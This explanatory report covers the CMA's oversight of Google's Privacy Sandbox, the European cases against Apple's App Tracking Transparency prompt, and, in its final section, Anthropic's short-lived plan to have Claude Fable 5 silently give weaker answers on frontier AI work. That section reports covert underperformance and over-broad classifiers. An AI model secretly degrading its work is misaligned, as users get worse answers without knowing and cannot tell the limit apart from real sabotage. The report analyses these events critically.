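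These retreats helped ad companies but left more ways to recognise people without cookies. The CMA had itself acknowledged that a change bringing Google closer to data protection law could hurt ad companies and publishers. It is hard to tell how far the CMA's pressure caused the retreats.

Google also missed its revised date of late 2023. In April 2024 it agreed with the CMA to delay again, to early 2025, so that they could settle the remaining problems and study the results of ongoing tests.

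### How the 2024 tests worked

In November 2022 the CMA published a framework for testing the tools, and in June and October 2023 it published guidance for other firms. Chrome then put randomly chosen browsers, covering about 10 percent of its traffic, into four groups.

| Group of browsers | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | In use | Not used for bidding |
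| Label only | 7.5% | Present, but testers ignored them | In use |
| Tools only | 0.75% | Blocked | In use |
| Neither | 0.25% | Blocked | Blocked |

From January 2024, 1 percent of Chrome traffic lost third-party cookies. The gap between the normal browsers and the tools-only browsers shows what Google's plan would have cost the industry at that stage, while comparing the tools-only browsers with those that had neither cookies nor tools shows how much the tools helped.

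The label-only group gave firms a much larger sample, but a company that ignored cookies could be bidding against firms outside the test that still used them, which would make its losses look too large.

According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), 25 businesses sent in reports, and 23 of them, not counting Google, supplied results. Google ran its main test between January and March 2024, before most other firms had started in earnest. The testing period closed at the end of June.

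### What publishers and advertisers lost

The table compares browsers using the new tools with normal browsers. Display & Video 360 and Google Ads are Google's tools for buying ads, and Ad Manager and AdSense are its tools for selling them.

| Measure | Google's results | Other firms' results |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher revenue per ad shown | −27% (Ad Manager), −15% (AdSense) | Median −30%, range about −20% to −50% (10 testers) |
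| Total publisher revenue | −21% (Ad Manager), −18% (AdSense) | −43%, −58%, −74% (3 testers) |
| Advertisers' spending | −14% (Display & Video 360), −11% (Google Ads) | −42%, −60%, −67% (3 testers) |
| Delay in showing an ad | Not reported | From +19% to about +200% (3 testers) |

Advertisers' sales per dollar also fell, by 32 percent on Display & Video 360 but by only 3 percent on Google Ads.

The outside firms' losses in spending look far worse than Google's, partly because of the kind of advertising they sold. Retargeting depends heavily on recognising the same person on another site. Google's own retargeting campaigns on Display & Video 360 lost 47 to 51 percent of their spending, close to what the outside firms reported. A company such as Criteo, which relies on retargeting, therefore stood to lose more than one with a broader business.

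The new tools recovered some of the loss. The economists Shunto Kobayashi, Garrett Johnson and Zhengrong Gu ran a test with an ad company and found that Protected Audience recovered 46 percent of the clicks lost without cookies and 43 percent of the sales that followed a click. But after allowing for ads that never appeared because the page was too slow, they found that it brought in only about 3 percent of what publishers would otherwise earn per ad. Topics added very little, with two selling platforms estimating that it raised revenue per ad by about 4 percent over choosing ads by the content of the page.

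Attribution Reporting, the tool for counting sales, did badly outside Google's own sites. Google counted the same sales with the tool and with cookies. On two of its three advertising products, the counts differed by more than 20 percent for over two-thirds of the campaigns that tracked sales after a click. They differed by that much for over 95 percent of campaigns that tracked sales after someone had only seen an ad. On Google's own sites, the counts differed that much for only 15 percent of Search campaigns and 25 percent of YouTube campaigns. One ad company also found that the random noise in the reports favoured larger advertisers, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

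These results give some support to the CMA's original fear that advertisers would move their money to Google's own sites. Search would have lost less than 10 percent of its revenue. But YouTube would have lost between 10 and 20 percent, as much as some independent ad companies, and the CMA found that some outside firms did no worse than Google. In two ad companies' tests, the share of spending through Google's selling tools roughly tripled. The CMA gave this little weight because few rival platforms were ready for the new auctions, and it expected the effect to fade if more firms joined.

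### How far to trust the numbers

Some flaws in the tests exaggerated the losses. Few ad companies had built support for the new tools, so fewer bidders competed for the ad space. Advertisers could also move their budgets to the 99 percent of traffic that still had cookies, which they couldn't have done if Google had removed cookies for everyone. Google was still improving the tools, and the firms were still learning to use them.

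Other flaws hid some of the losses. Many selling platforms failed to pass on the labels that showed which group a browser was in, and Criteo estimated that ignoring the missing labels could overstate publishers' revenue in the test group by around 50 percent. Google's headline figures left out traffic that the tools did not yet support. Any average per ad shown also left out the slowest pages, because no ad was shown on them.

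The 30 percent fall in revenue per ad is probably the most reliable figure, because ten firms measured it in similar ways and all found a fall. The CMA still treated it as a snapshot of early 2024. The tests are good evidence that the tools were not ready, but much weaker evidence of how they would have worked after a few years of general use.

### Google changes its mind twice

On 16 July 2024, Google's *Learnings from Privacy Sandbox Testing* (Cone, 2024) stated that products built on the Privacy Sandbox tools could serve and measure ads without third-party cookies. Six days later, Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and published the results of its main test. It planned instead to show every Chrome user a prompt asking whether to keep or restrict them.

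The CMA thought a prompt could still do much of the original harm. Some users would keep the cookies, but the number would depend on the prompt's wording and design, which Google would control. In September the CMA said the commitments needed updating, and it negotiated with Google through the winter. It published no assessment for the last quarter of 2024 because the talks were continuing, so outsiders had the least information about the plan while it was changing the most. Some told Google they could not see how the prompt would differ from removing the cookies. Google (2025) published its reply after it had cancelled the prompt.

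The CMA asked Google about its plans on 11 April 2025. Google replied on 16 April that it did not intend to introduce the prompt, and announced this publicly on 22 April. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) gave several reasons, including disagreement in the industry, wider use of other privacy technologies and changes in regulation, but did not mention the test results. Chrome users could still block third-party cookies in their settings.

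Google asked the CMA on 7 May to release it from the commitments. On 13 June the CMA proposed to do so and published the test results, and it took comments until 4 July. On 17 October it released Google, and Google announced it was retiring Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting, the hiding of IP addresses and the successor to First-Party Sets. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, cited "low levels of adoption" and feedback about how useful the tools would be. Google kept a few less contested features, including one that gives an outside company a separate cookie for each website so that it cannot use the cookie to follow people from site to site.

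The CMA cited an independent study from September 2025 in which Garrett Johnson found that fewer than 20 percent of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions and that use had stayed flat since April. Topics was used on 13 percent of page loads, and Google expected the share to fall, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Chrome's notice about withdrawing the tool.

*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how the tools were used, based on weekly visits to the 10,000 most popular websites over six months. A handful of companies accounted for most of the use, and their activity was already declining before Google announced it would retire the tools. This fits the incentives, since few firms would rebuild their systems around weaker tools once they knew cookies would stay.

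### Fifteen objections

All fifteen organisations that responded to the consultation, including ad companies, publishers and trade associations, opposed the release. They made four main arguments.

Several respondents objected that Google could change its mind again, since it had announced a decision without promising to stick to it. Some feared that it would steer people into Incognito mode, which blocks third-party cookies by default. The CMA relied on Google's written statements that it had no plans to do either. It added that Incognito accounted for less than 10 percent of browsing on Android and Windows devices, and that it could fine a firm for giving it false information.

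The threat of a fine gives limited reassurance, because a truthful statement of current plans does not become false when the plans change. Google also qualified what it told the CMA on 7 May, saying it would not materially reduce the information available for tracking in normal browsing, except where it had to respond to specific privacy or security issues or to legal changes. Those exceptions include privacy, the reason Google originally gave for removing the cookies.

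**Google could still use the remaining tools to favour its own ad business.** Seven respondents wanted the CMA to keep the ban on discrimination in some form. The CMA replied that the tools mattered little to competition while cookies were available. One association called this circular, arguing that the tools were unimportant only because the commitments had restrained Google. The CMA answered that they were unimportant because cookies worked better, which fits the test results. Google's decision to retire most of the tools made the dispute largely moot.

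The CMA's reply about Google Ad Manager was less convincing. The CMA had raised the top-level seller problem as a potential concern in three of its reports, but now said it had never been within the scope of the case, which was about Chrome's power. Firms that had relied on those reports could reasonably feel let down, although the retirement of Protected Audience had made the problem moot.

Google was again telling outsiders too little. In its April announcement, it did not say which tools it would keep, and two respondents said that its changes of direction had cost them money. The CMA answered that unequal information had been a competition problem only because Google was about to remove the cookies. That is a narrow reading, since a firm deciding in the summer of 2025 whether to invest in Protected Audience still needed to know whether the tool would exist in the autumn.

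**The CMA was relying on conditions that might not last.** It said that the law requires reasonable grounds to believe that its concerns no longer arise, not proof that they could never return. It thought the burden of monitoring was no longer justified. This seems legally right, but in practice a return to the old plan would mean a new case, and the first one took 13 months to produce commitments. A publisher suggested setting thresholds that would bring the commitments back automatically, but the CMA said it had no legal means to do so.

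The CMA has stronger powers than it had in 2022. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can give a firm "strategic market status" and then impose rules on its conduct, and it gave Google that status in search a week before the release. It could still have held Google to a short promise to give notice before restricting cookies, which would have burdened Google little if it really had no such plans. The CMA considered keeping or changing the commitments and saw no material benefit. One ad company said it understood that Google had already rejected an attempt to update them, and warned that the release would look like capitulation. The CMA replied that those talks had concerned the prompt, which was no longer going ahead.

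### What each side got

The ad companies and publishers that compete with Google kept third-party cookies, as most of them had wanted. Movement for an Open Web, the advocacy group behind the original complaint, also got what it wanted on that point. But the firms had spent years preparing for a change that never came, and one ad company told the CMA that taking part in its process had sometimes been very expensive. They also lost their protection against a second attempt by Google to remove the cookies. According to Digiday's *The CMA tosses Google's Privacy Sandbox a lifeline*, some in the industry worried that releasing Google from its commitments was a win for the company.

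People who wanted less tracking gained almost nothing. Chrome still allows third-party cookies unless the user changes the settings, and Grib and colleagues found that 75 percent of the websites they visited used ordinary third-party cookies. CPO Magazine's *Google Seemingly Surrenders on Third Party Cookies* judged that Google had abandoned the project's central purpose. Google was also to restore the old settings for the 1 percent of users whose cookies it had blocked for the tests.

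Keeping the cookies may harm privacy less than it seems. Removing them would have ended the easiest method of tracking, but the replacements would have brought their own risks. Grib and colleagues cite research showing that companies could combine several weeks of Topics data to re-identify people, and that Protected Audience could leak information about users.

Google spent about six years on tools that it mostly dropped, but it paid no fine and kept its data from Search, YouTube and Android. It is still working on a common way to measure ads through the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and people from Mozilla and Meta have contributed to the draft. Google would find it harder to tilt a standard written by several browser makers towards its own business than one it controlled alone.

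### Why Google gave up

The supervision most clearly affected the timetable. The CMA agreed the April 2024 delay with Google and insisted that the prompt would need new commitments. It also shaped the tests and got other firms to take part, so Google was no longer the main source of evidence about its own tools. Without the CMA, Google might well have removed the cookies while the tools were still weak. But it would have struggled to meet its original 2022 date anyway, because the tools became generally available only in 2023 and 2024.

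The test results gave Google a commercial reason to stop. In the model of raising rivals' costs, an expensive rule benefits a dominant firm only if it hurts competitors much more than the firm itself. Search would have lost little, and Google might have gained if advertisers had moved there. But its display business and YouTube would both have lost revenue, at least at first, and publishers would have blamed Google for their own losses. Google would have accepted all this for an uncertain advantage, while a regulator that could reopen its case was monitoring it.

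Google was also under pressure in the United States, where the Department of Justice wanted a court to make it sell Chrome. The trial was under way when Google cancelled the prompt, and *Google Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies Settings, Lets Users 'Make an Informed Choice'* (Crouse) reports that an OpenAI representative told the court it would be interested in buying the browser. In February 2025, *Google admits major Privacy Sandbox failures in CMA report* (Buaya, 2025) quoted a suggestion that Google was pulling back ahead of the next stage of the American case. Google had an obvious reason not to use Chrome in a way that would hurt other ad companies while a judge was deciding whether it should keep the browser. Google did not give this as a reason, so it is an inference from the timing.

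Most likely, the CMA delayed the plan long enough for the tests to show how much it would cost, and Google then decided the plan was not worth the legal risk. The evidence does not show whether Google would have gone ahead if the tools had performed better.

The CMA met its own aim, since Google did not use the removal of cookies to weaken its competitors. But the commitments were supposed to produce something close to the neutral rule in the worked example, and the result was no rule at all. Google never started the standstill, so the CMA never had to decide on a finished design, and the two regulators never said how large a fall in publishers' revenue they would have accepted in exchange for less tracking.

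## Apple's tracking prompt and the fines that followed

Apple restricted the same kind of tracking on iPhones and iPads without waiting for a regulator to review the design. Its App Tracking Transparency measure took effect on 26 April 2021, almost ten months before the CMA accepted Google's promises, and is still in force. Competition authorities in France and Italy have fined Apple over how it works, and Apple has agreed to redesign it in Germany and Poland.

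### What the prompt asks

Each iPhone and iPad has an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), which ad companies use to recognise the same device in different apps. The IDFA does for apps roughly what a third-party cookie does for websites.

Since April 2021, an app has needed the user's permission to get the IDFA. When someone first opens the app, they see a prompt to allow or refuse tracking of their activity across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote most of the prompt's text, and the app's publisher can add one or two sentences of explanation. If the user refuses, the app can still show ads, but it can't get the IDFA. *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), an advertising trade press article from PPC Land, reports that the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found no other technical method equally suitable for exchanging data between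 companies.

Apple also sells personalised ads, for example in the App Store, and bases them on data from its own services and devices. It defines tracking as combining one company's data with another's, so its own ads don't count as tracking. At first, it did not ask users of its own apps for consent. Later it added a consent window, which differs from the one it requires of other developers.

| | Other companies' apps | Apple's own apps |
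|---|---|---|
| What the window asks about | "Tracking" | "Personalised advertising" |
| First button | Refuse | Accept |
| Second button | Accept | Refuse |
| Most consent windows a user may see | Four | Two |
| What one consent covers | One app | All of Apple's apps |

The counts of four and two come from the Bundeskartellamt (2025), and *Is Apple restricting competition?* (2025), by the Polish competition authority UOKiK, describes the buttons. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), called the order of the buttons "particularly damning". Apple also put a warning hand symbol in the window for other companies' apps.

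Other companies' apps need extra windows mainly because European data protection law requires consent before an app uses personal data for targeted ads. Apple's prompt did not meet the legal requirements, so publishers had to ask users twice, once to comply with the law and once to follow Apple's rules. Some also showed a window beforehand to explain why Apple's prompt was about to appear.

Users had to agree twice to be tracked, but could refuse with one answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 percent of people would accept each window. If their two answers were unrelated, only 36 percent would accept both. People who agree once are probably more likely to agree again, so the real drop would be smaller.

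### The French fine

Associations of publishers, ad agencies and other advertising businesses complained to the French competition authority in October 2020, six months before the prompt took effect, and asked for interim measures. The authority refused them on 17 March 2021 but kept investigating.

In March 2025, it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position in app distribution on iPhones and iPads between 26 April 2021 and 25 July 2023. Capital Brief's *Apple hit with €150m fine over tracking system* reports that this was the first fine by any antitrust authority over the prompt.

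In *Targeted advertising*, its announcement, France's Autorité de la concurrence accepted that the prompt had a legitimate aim and was likely to benefit users. A dominant firm may set stricter privacy rules than the law requires, provided it reconciles them with competition law. Apple lost because the way it implemented the prompt was neither necessary for protecting personal data nor proportionate to that aim.

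The authority considered the prompt unnecessary because the consent it collected was not legally valid, so publishers had to ask again. This is the weaker half of the reasoning, because the prompt gave users protection beyond the legal minimum. Apple enforces a refusal by withholding the IDFA, whereas a publisher's own consent window protects people only if the publisher respects their answer.

The finding on proportionality is much stronger, because a milder design was available. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, told the competition authority that making publishers ask twice for the same purpose was an "unnecessary and artificial complexity". It thought Apple could easily adapt its prompt to collect the legally required consent as well, without weakening the protection. This combined prompt corresponds to the neutral rule in the worked example.

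Apple also treated its own apps more leniently. The CNIL had separately fined it for not asking users of those apps for consent, and once Apple began asking, it needed only one window while publishers needed two. The competition authority found that small publishers suffered most because they depend on data from other companies. The marketing firm Ad4Screen told the authority that companies with large stores of their own data, such as Meta and Google, could improve their services without the IDFA.

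The French authority did not tell Apple how to change the prompt. Its president, Benoît Cœuré, said it was up to the company to comply. Apple pointed out that the decision required no specific changes, in a response quoted by Paganini in *France's antitrust authority fines Apple €150M*. Apple appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations from the case but had not yet ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

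### The Italian fine

On 22 December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced a €98.6 million fine over the rules Apple had applied since April 2021. It defined the market as the supply to developers of platforms for distributing apps to iOS users, and called Apple "super-dominant" in it. Like the French authority, it accepted that Apple could have a privacy objective but found the terms disproportionate, because Apple could have given users the same protection while letting developers ask once.

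Portolano's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, a law firm's summary, classes the case as exploitation, in which a dominant firm imposes unfair terms on businesses that depend on it. The authority does not have to show that the firm drove out competitors. The double request made it harder for developers to collect data, which reduced the value of their ad space and harmed advertisers and ad intermediaries. The theory fits the facts rather well, since app publishers are mainly Apple's customers and compete with it for advertising only to some extent. But Portolano also reports a finding closer to self-preferencing, that Apple favoured its own ads because it could collect more valuable data than other developers.

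Apple said it would appeal, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025).

### What the prompt changed

Neither authority gave a figure in its announcement for what publishers lost, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The CMA had results from tests in which Google blocked cookies in only some browsers. But Apple's rule applied to every app on the new version of its software, so researchers have had to find a comparison elsewhere.

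PPC Land reports that between 11 and 15 percent of users agreed to tracking after the launch. The measurement company Adjust put the average at 38 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier. The two sources may count different users, so comparing their figures does not reliably show how much consent has grown. Even at 38 percent, most people refuse. Some of them surely dislike being tracked, but a warning symbol and a refusal button at the top would have increased refusals among people with no strong view.

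Apple had another possible motive besides its own ads. It often takes a commission on app sales and in-app purchases but generally gets no share of publishers' advertising revenue. If the prompt made ads less profitable and publishers charged users instead, Apple would earn more. According to PPC Land, the Bundeskartellamt found that up to 60 percent of app publishers' turnover depended on Apple's distribution system, so even a modest shift from ads to user payments could earn Apple a lot.

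Reinhold Kesler looked for this shift over four years, using apps on Google Play, the Android store, as a control group. If the same general trends affected both stores, the prompt would explain a gap that opened between them after April 2021. According to PPC Land, Kesler found that the prompt increased the share of App Store apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in every 10,000.

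That effect is tiny, which is evidence against the idea that the prompt drove publishers to charge upfront for their apps. But it is weak evidence about whether their revenue fell, because a publisher can lose advertising income and keep its app free. Many publishers also sell subscriptions or extra features instead of charging upfront. Publishers that offer the same app in both stores might also have changed their prices in both, which would make the measured gap too small.

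Apple's advertising business has grown since it introduced the tracking prompt. According to PPC Land, Apple Ads reached the top tier of the measurement company Singular's 2026 ranking of mobile ad networks. The prompt may have helped by weakening rival networks, but Apple has also added new ad space, such as in Maps, so its growth alone is poor evidence of an unfair advantage.

### Apple's defence and the privacy regulators

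Apple says it built the feature to protect users, not to benefit itself, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). Apple told the Bundeskartellamt that the prompt goes beyond the legal minimum and helps it compete by offering strong data protection. That is a reasonable argument for having a prompt, but it does not explain why Apple used a gentler one for its own ads.

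Apple has a reason for treating the two kinds of data differently. iPhone users know that Apple handles their data, but may never have heard of the ad companies that receive the IDFA. UOKiK answers that the practical effect is the same, since either way a company profiles the person and picks ads to match. Its example is Barbara, who accepts personalised ads from Apple and refuses "tracking" by other apps, even though Apple collects and uses her data in an identical way. The example overstates the similarity, because Apple does not combine data across companies. But UOKiK is right that Barbara would learn little about this difference from the wording of the two windows.

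Privacy regulators mostly liked the prompt but did not think the law required it. Germany's data protection authorities considered it good policy, partly because not all publishers comply fully with the law. Poland's data protection authority confirmed that privacy legislation did not require the prompt. France's CNIL wanted to keep the protection but remove the duplicate request. None of them defended the double request, which made it hard for Apple to present the competition cases as attacks on privacy.

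Apple warned in November 2025 that pressure might force it to withdraw its tracking prompt in Europe. It blamed what it called the data tracking industry, and advertising businesses had brought the complaints. But none of the authorities asked Apple to withdraw the prompt, so that would have been its own choice.

### Germany negotiates a new design

The Bundeskartellamt opened its case in June 2022 and sent Apple a preliminary assessment on 13 February 2025. The authority relied on Article 102 and on Section 19a of the German Competition Act, which lets it prohibit certain conduct, including self-preferencing, by companies it has declared to be of "paramount significance for competition across markets". Apple received that status in April 2023, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the designation in March 2025.

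The assessment raised three concerns. Apple's definition of tracking left out its own practice of combining data across its services. Other companies' apps could have to show up to four windows, compared with two for Apple's. The design steered people towards accepting Apple's use of their data and refusing everyone else's. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said the question was whether Apple could apply stricter criteria to other companies than to itself.

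Apple rejected the assessment but offered commitments, which the Bundeskartellamt made binding in a decision dated 13 August 2026. The authority imposed no fine and made no finding of infringement. ZAW, an advertising association among the complainants, nevertheless titled its statement *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) and complained that the commitments fell short.

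Apple must remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and make the wording and button order of its two prompts more alike. Publishers get up to 4,000 characters, roughly 650 words, to explain why they want to show personalised ads. They also get a button that leads to a page with detailed settings. A publisher can then choose how to handle the two requests:

- It can combine them in one prompt, where a single answer counts for both, if the prompt contains everything data protection law requires.
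- It can keep its own consent window and have Apple's prompt mention that the user has already agreed there. If the user refuses in the publisher's window, it may not show Apple's prompt.
- It can go on using two unconnected windows, with the new wording in Apple's.

Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The commitments last seven years from then, and Reuters reports in *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026) that a trustee will monitor them. They bind Apple only for users in Germany, but Hirst and Crofts report in *Apple settles German antitrust probe into app tracking policy with EU changes* (2026) that Apple will change the prompt's appearance and text across the EU.

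The new design solves the double request, at least for publishers that can meet the legal conditions for combining the two requests. Its benefit to users is less clear. In articles for the German news site Netzpolitik, Dachwitz (2026, *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*) expects longer and more complicated prompts, and Reuter (2026, *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*) argues that the authority has weakened a warning that worked fairly well.

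Reuter has a point about the word "tracking". The CNIL had listed the mention of tracking among the protections that an improved prompt would keep, yet Germany removed it because publishers found it alarming. The German authority could instead have made Apple's prompt for its own ads equally blunt. Competition law requires equal treatment but gives little guidance on whether everyone should get the stricter prompt or the milder one.

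Mundt said the aim was a free and informed decision, not more consent, and publishers will have to accept whatever consent rates result. That is a fair aim, but 650 words written by a company that wants users to consent may not inform them better than two sentences did. If consent rises sharply after the change, it will be hard to tell whether the old prompt pushed people to refuse or the new one pushes them to agree.

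Apple also keeps its separate prompt for its own ads. According to PPC Land, the final objections concerned the steering and the double request. The definition of tracking seems unchanged. Apple can still combine data from its own services without calling it tracking, much as the British commitments would have let Google use people's searches to choose their ads on YouTube.

### Poland and Romania

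UOKiK, Poland's competition authority, announced an investigation in December 2021 and brought charges on 25 November 2025. It accepted commitments on 19 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Apple over alleged abuse of a dominant position*. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) describes a remedy similar to Germany's. Apple will use neutral notices for its own apps and for others, drop the word "tracking" and let developers link to detailed privacy information. It must also appoint an independent liaison officer to handle publishers' complaints in Polish or English. The changes are due within two months of the decision becoming final.

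The Romanian authority suspects that Apple favoured its own advertising services by encouraging users to limit other apps' access to the IDFA, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s Competition Council investigating Apple for possible abuse of dominant position*. The case was still open in August 2026, when *Apple va aplica o serie de modificări la o funcție de iPhone* (Barză, 2026) listed Romania among the countries investigating the prompt.

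| Country | Outcome | Announced | Time since the prompt took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €150 million fine | March 2025 | 3 years 11 months |
| Italy | €98.6 million fine | December 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
| Germany | Commitments, no fine | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Poland | Commitments | October 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| Romania | Open in August 2026 | | |

### Judging a measure before or after it takes effect

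The British and French authorities received similar complaints in autumn 2020. In January 2021 the CMA opened the case that led to its supervision of Google, and in March the French authority declined to stop Apple. Who lost out while the regulators worked depended on whether the change had taken effect. Apple let iPhone users refuse tracking from April 2021, and publishers lost data for years before anyone ruled on the design of its prompt. In Britain, Google's competitors kept their cookies throughout, but Chrome users never got the protection that Google had announced.

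An earlier review of Apple's prompt would probably have been better. Publishers needed only one request instead of two, which took no new technology and would have let Apple keep the rest of the prompt. The CNIL was already criticising the complexity in 2022, but Apple did not commit to a combined prompt until 2026. The fines did not make up for the delay, because they went to the state and did not restore publishers' lost advertising income.

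In March 2021, nobody had yet seen how users would respond to the two windows, and stopping the launch would have delayed a protection that the French authority considered legitimate. A temporary order limited to the double request might have avoided that delay, but the authority and the CNIL would have had to agree on a valid combined prompt within weeks.

Supervising Apple in advance would also have carried less risk of losing the protection. Google depended on cookies for part of its advertising business, so the tests gave it a reason to keep them. Apple's ads never used the IDFA, and Apple could promote the prompt to iPhone buyers, so it would probably have gone ahead even if a regulator had insisted on a fairer design.

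## Anthropic's limits on using Claude to build frontier AI

Google and Apple restricted what other companies could learn about people. AI companies can also restrict what customers do with the product itself. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a frontier lab, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In June 2026 it limited how much its newest public model would help customers, some of whom are also its competitors, build such models, citing safety. Researchers and developers protested, and Anthropic changed the limit within two days, far sooner than any regulator got Google or Apple to make a change.

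### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to a few vetted partners. For the general release, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that flag requests in restricted categories. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This is called a fallback. Anthropic did the same with suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

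Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well and without notifying the user, according to the original passage reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many chips, and chip design. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

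Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could alter the text of a request before the model read it, add steering vectors (patterns of numbers that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal calculations, or adjust a small part of the model with extra training to make it worse at certain tasks. The customer would receive what looked like a normal Fable 5 answer, presumably at the normal price, which was twice that of Anthropic's Opus models.

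### From hidden to visible

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limit visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It published a revised card the next day.

According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), a flagged request on Claude's website or in its apps goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal that states the reason. They can also choose to have an Opus model answer automatically.

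In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit. People can probe a visible limit because they can see from the notices which requests cross it. To make such a limit hold, a lab has to set it with a wide margin, which takes time to get right and flags more harmless work. A hidden limit reveals much less, so the lab can keep it closer to the work it wants to block. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and with few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake), so it hid the limit.

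As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 of every million requests concern frontier development. A narrow classifier might catch 240 of them and flag 60 harmless requests, for a total of 300, or 0.03 percent of all requests. A wide one might catch 290 but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

| Per million requests | Narrow, hidden limit | Wide, visible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier requests flagged | 240 | 290 |
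| Harmless requests flagged | 60 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmless | 20% | 78% |

In this example, the visible limit affects many more innocent customers, but each loses less. They know what happened, they still get an answer from a good model if they use the apps, and they can ask elsewhere. The 60 customers under the hidden limit might build on a bad answer without ever learning why it was bad. They also can't report the mistake, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim of few false positives.

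The change led to more mistakes. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and it admitted in the revised card that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy."

Anthropic had also announced the hidden limit in a public document, so a well-funded rival would have known to be suspicious of Fable 5's answers. A small team that had not read the document would not have known, so the limit was likely to work best against the developers who posed the least risk.

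### The safety reason and how well it fits

Anthropic gave two related concerns in the card. One was the overall pace of AI development, though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. The other, quoted from its February 2026 risk report, was that Claude might speed up other developers whose models pose similar dangers but who may lack equal safeguards. Anthropic added that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this through classifiers avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

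The last point fits poorly with the others. The terms forbid competing models however careful their developers are, so enforcing them protects Anthropic's business at least as directly as it protects the public. One heading in the revised card refers to the original measure as "our competitive use safeguards". A heading is weak evidence of motive, but European authorities look for internal documents that support a firm's stated justification, and this heading would not support Anthropic's.

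The limit is also broader than the second concern, because it treats a developer with safeguards as good as Anthropic's the same as one with none. Anthropic handles this better in cybersecurity and biomedical research, where, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work can apply for access with fewer restrictions. Neither programme is meant for people building AI models. A similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards would be a less restrictive alternative. Someone independent would have to do the vetting, because otherwise Anthropic would be deciding which of its competitors were safe enough to buy its best product.

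An unrestricted Fable 5 would probably have given rivals useful help but fallen well short of doubling their pace of progress, so preventing that help had only modest value for safety. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The company also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached conclusions consistent with this.

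### What the critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, who had most recently led open-model work at the research institute AI2, made the most detailed case against the hidden limit on AI research in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology as consistent, even if frustrating, but thought the hidden one seemed to have more to do with Anthropic's competitive position. Lambert asked why AI research didn't get a classifier and a fallback like the other fields, which was a good question because Anthropic was already using that milder design. Anthropic adopted it for AI research two days later. Lambert gave the company credit but said the change had not fully repaired trust.

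Lambert also called a model that becomes less capable without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI". Anthropic's card listed a similar behavior, undermining research inside other well-resourced AI developers, among the ways a misaligned Claude could cause serious harm. Anthropic chose the hidden limit and announced it in general terms, and a model sabotaging research on its own would be far more worrying. But a developer who received a weakened answer could not have known whether the limit or sabotage by the model was the cause, so the limit would have made real sabotage harder to detect.

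Goldman collected several other objections. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

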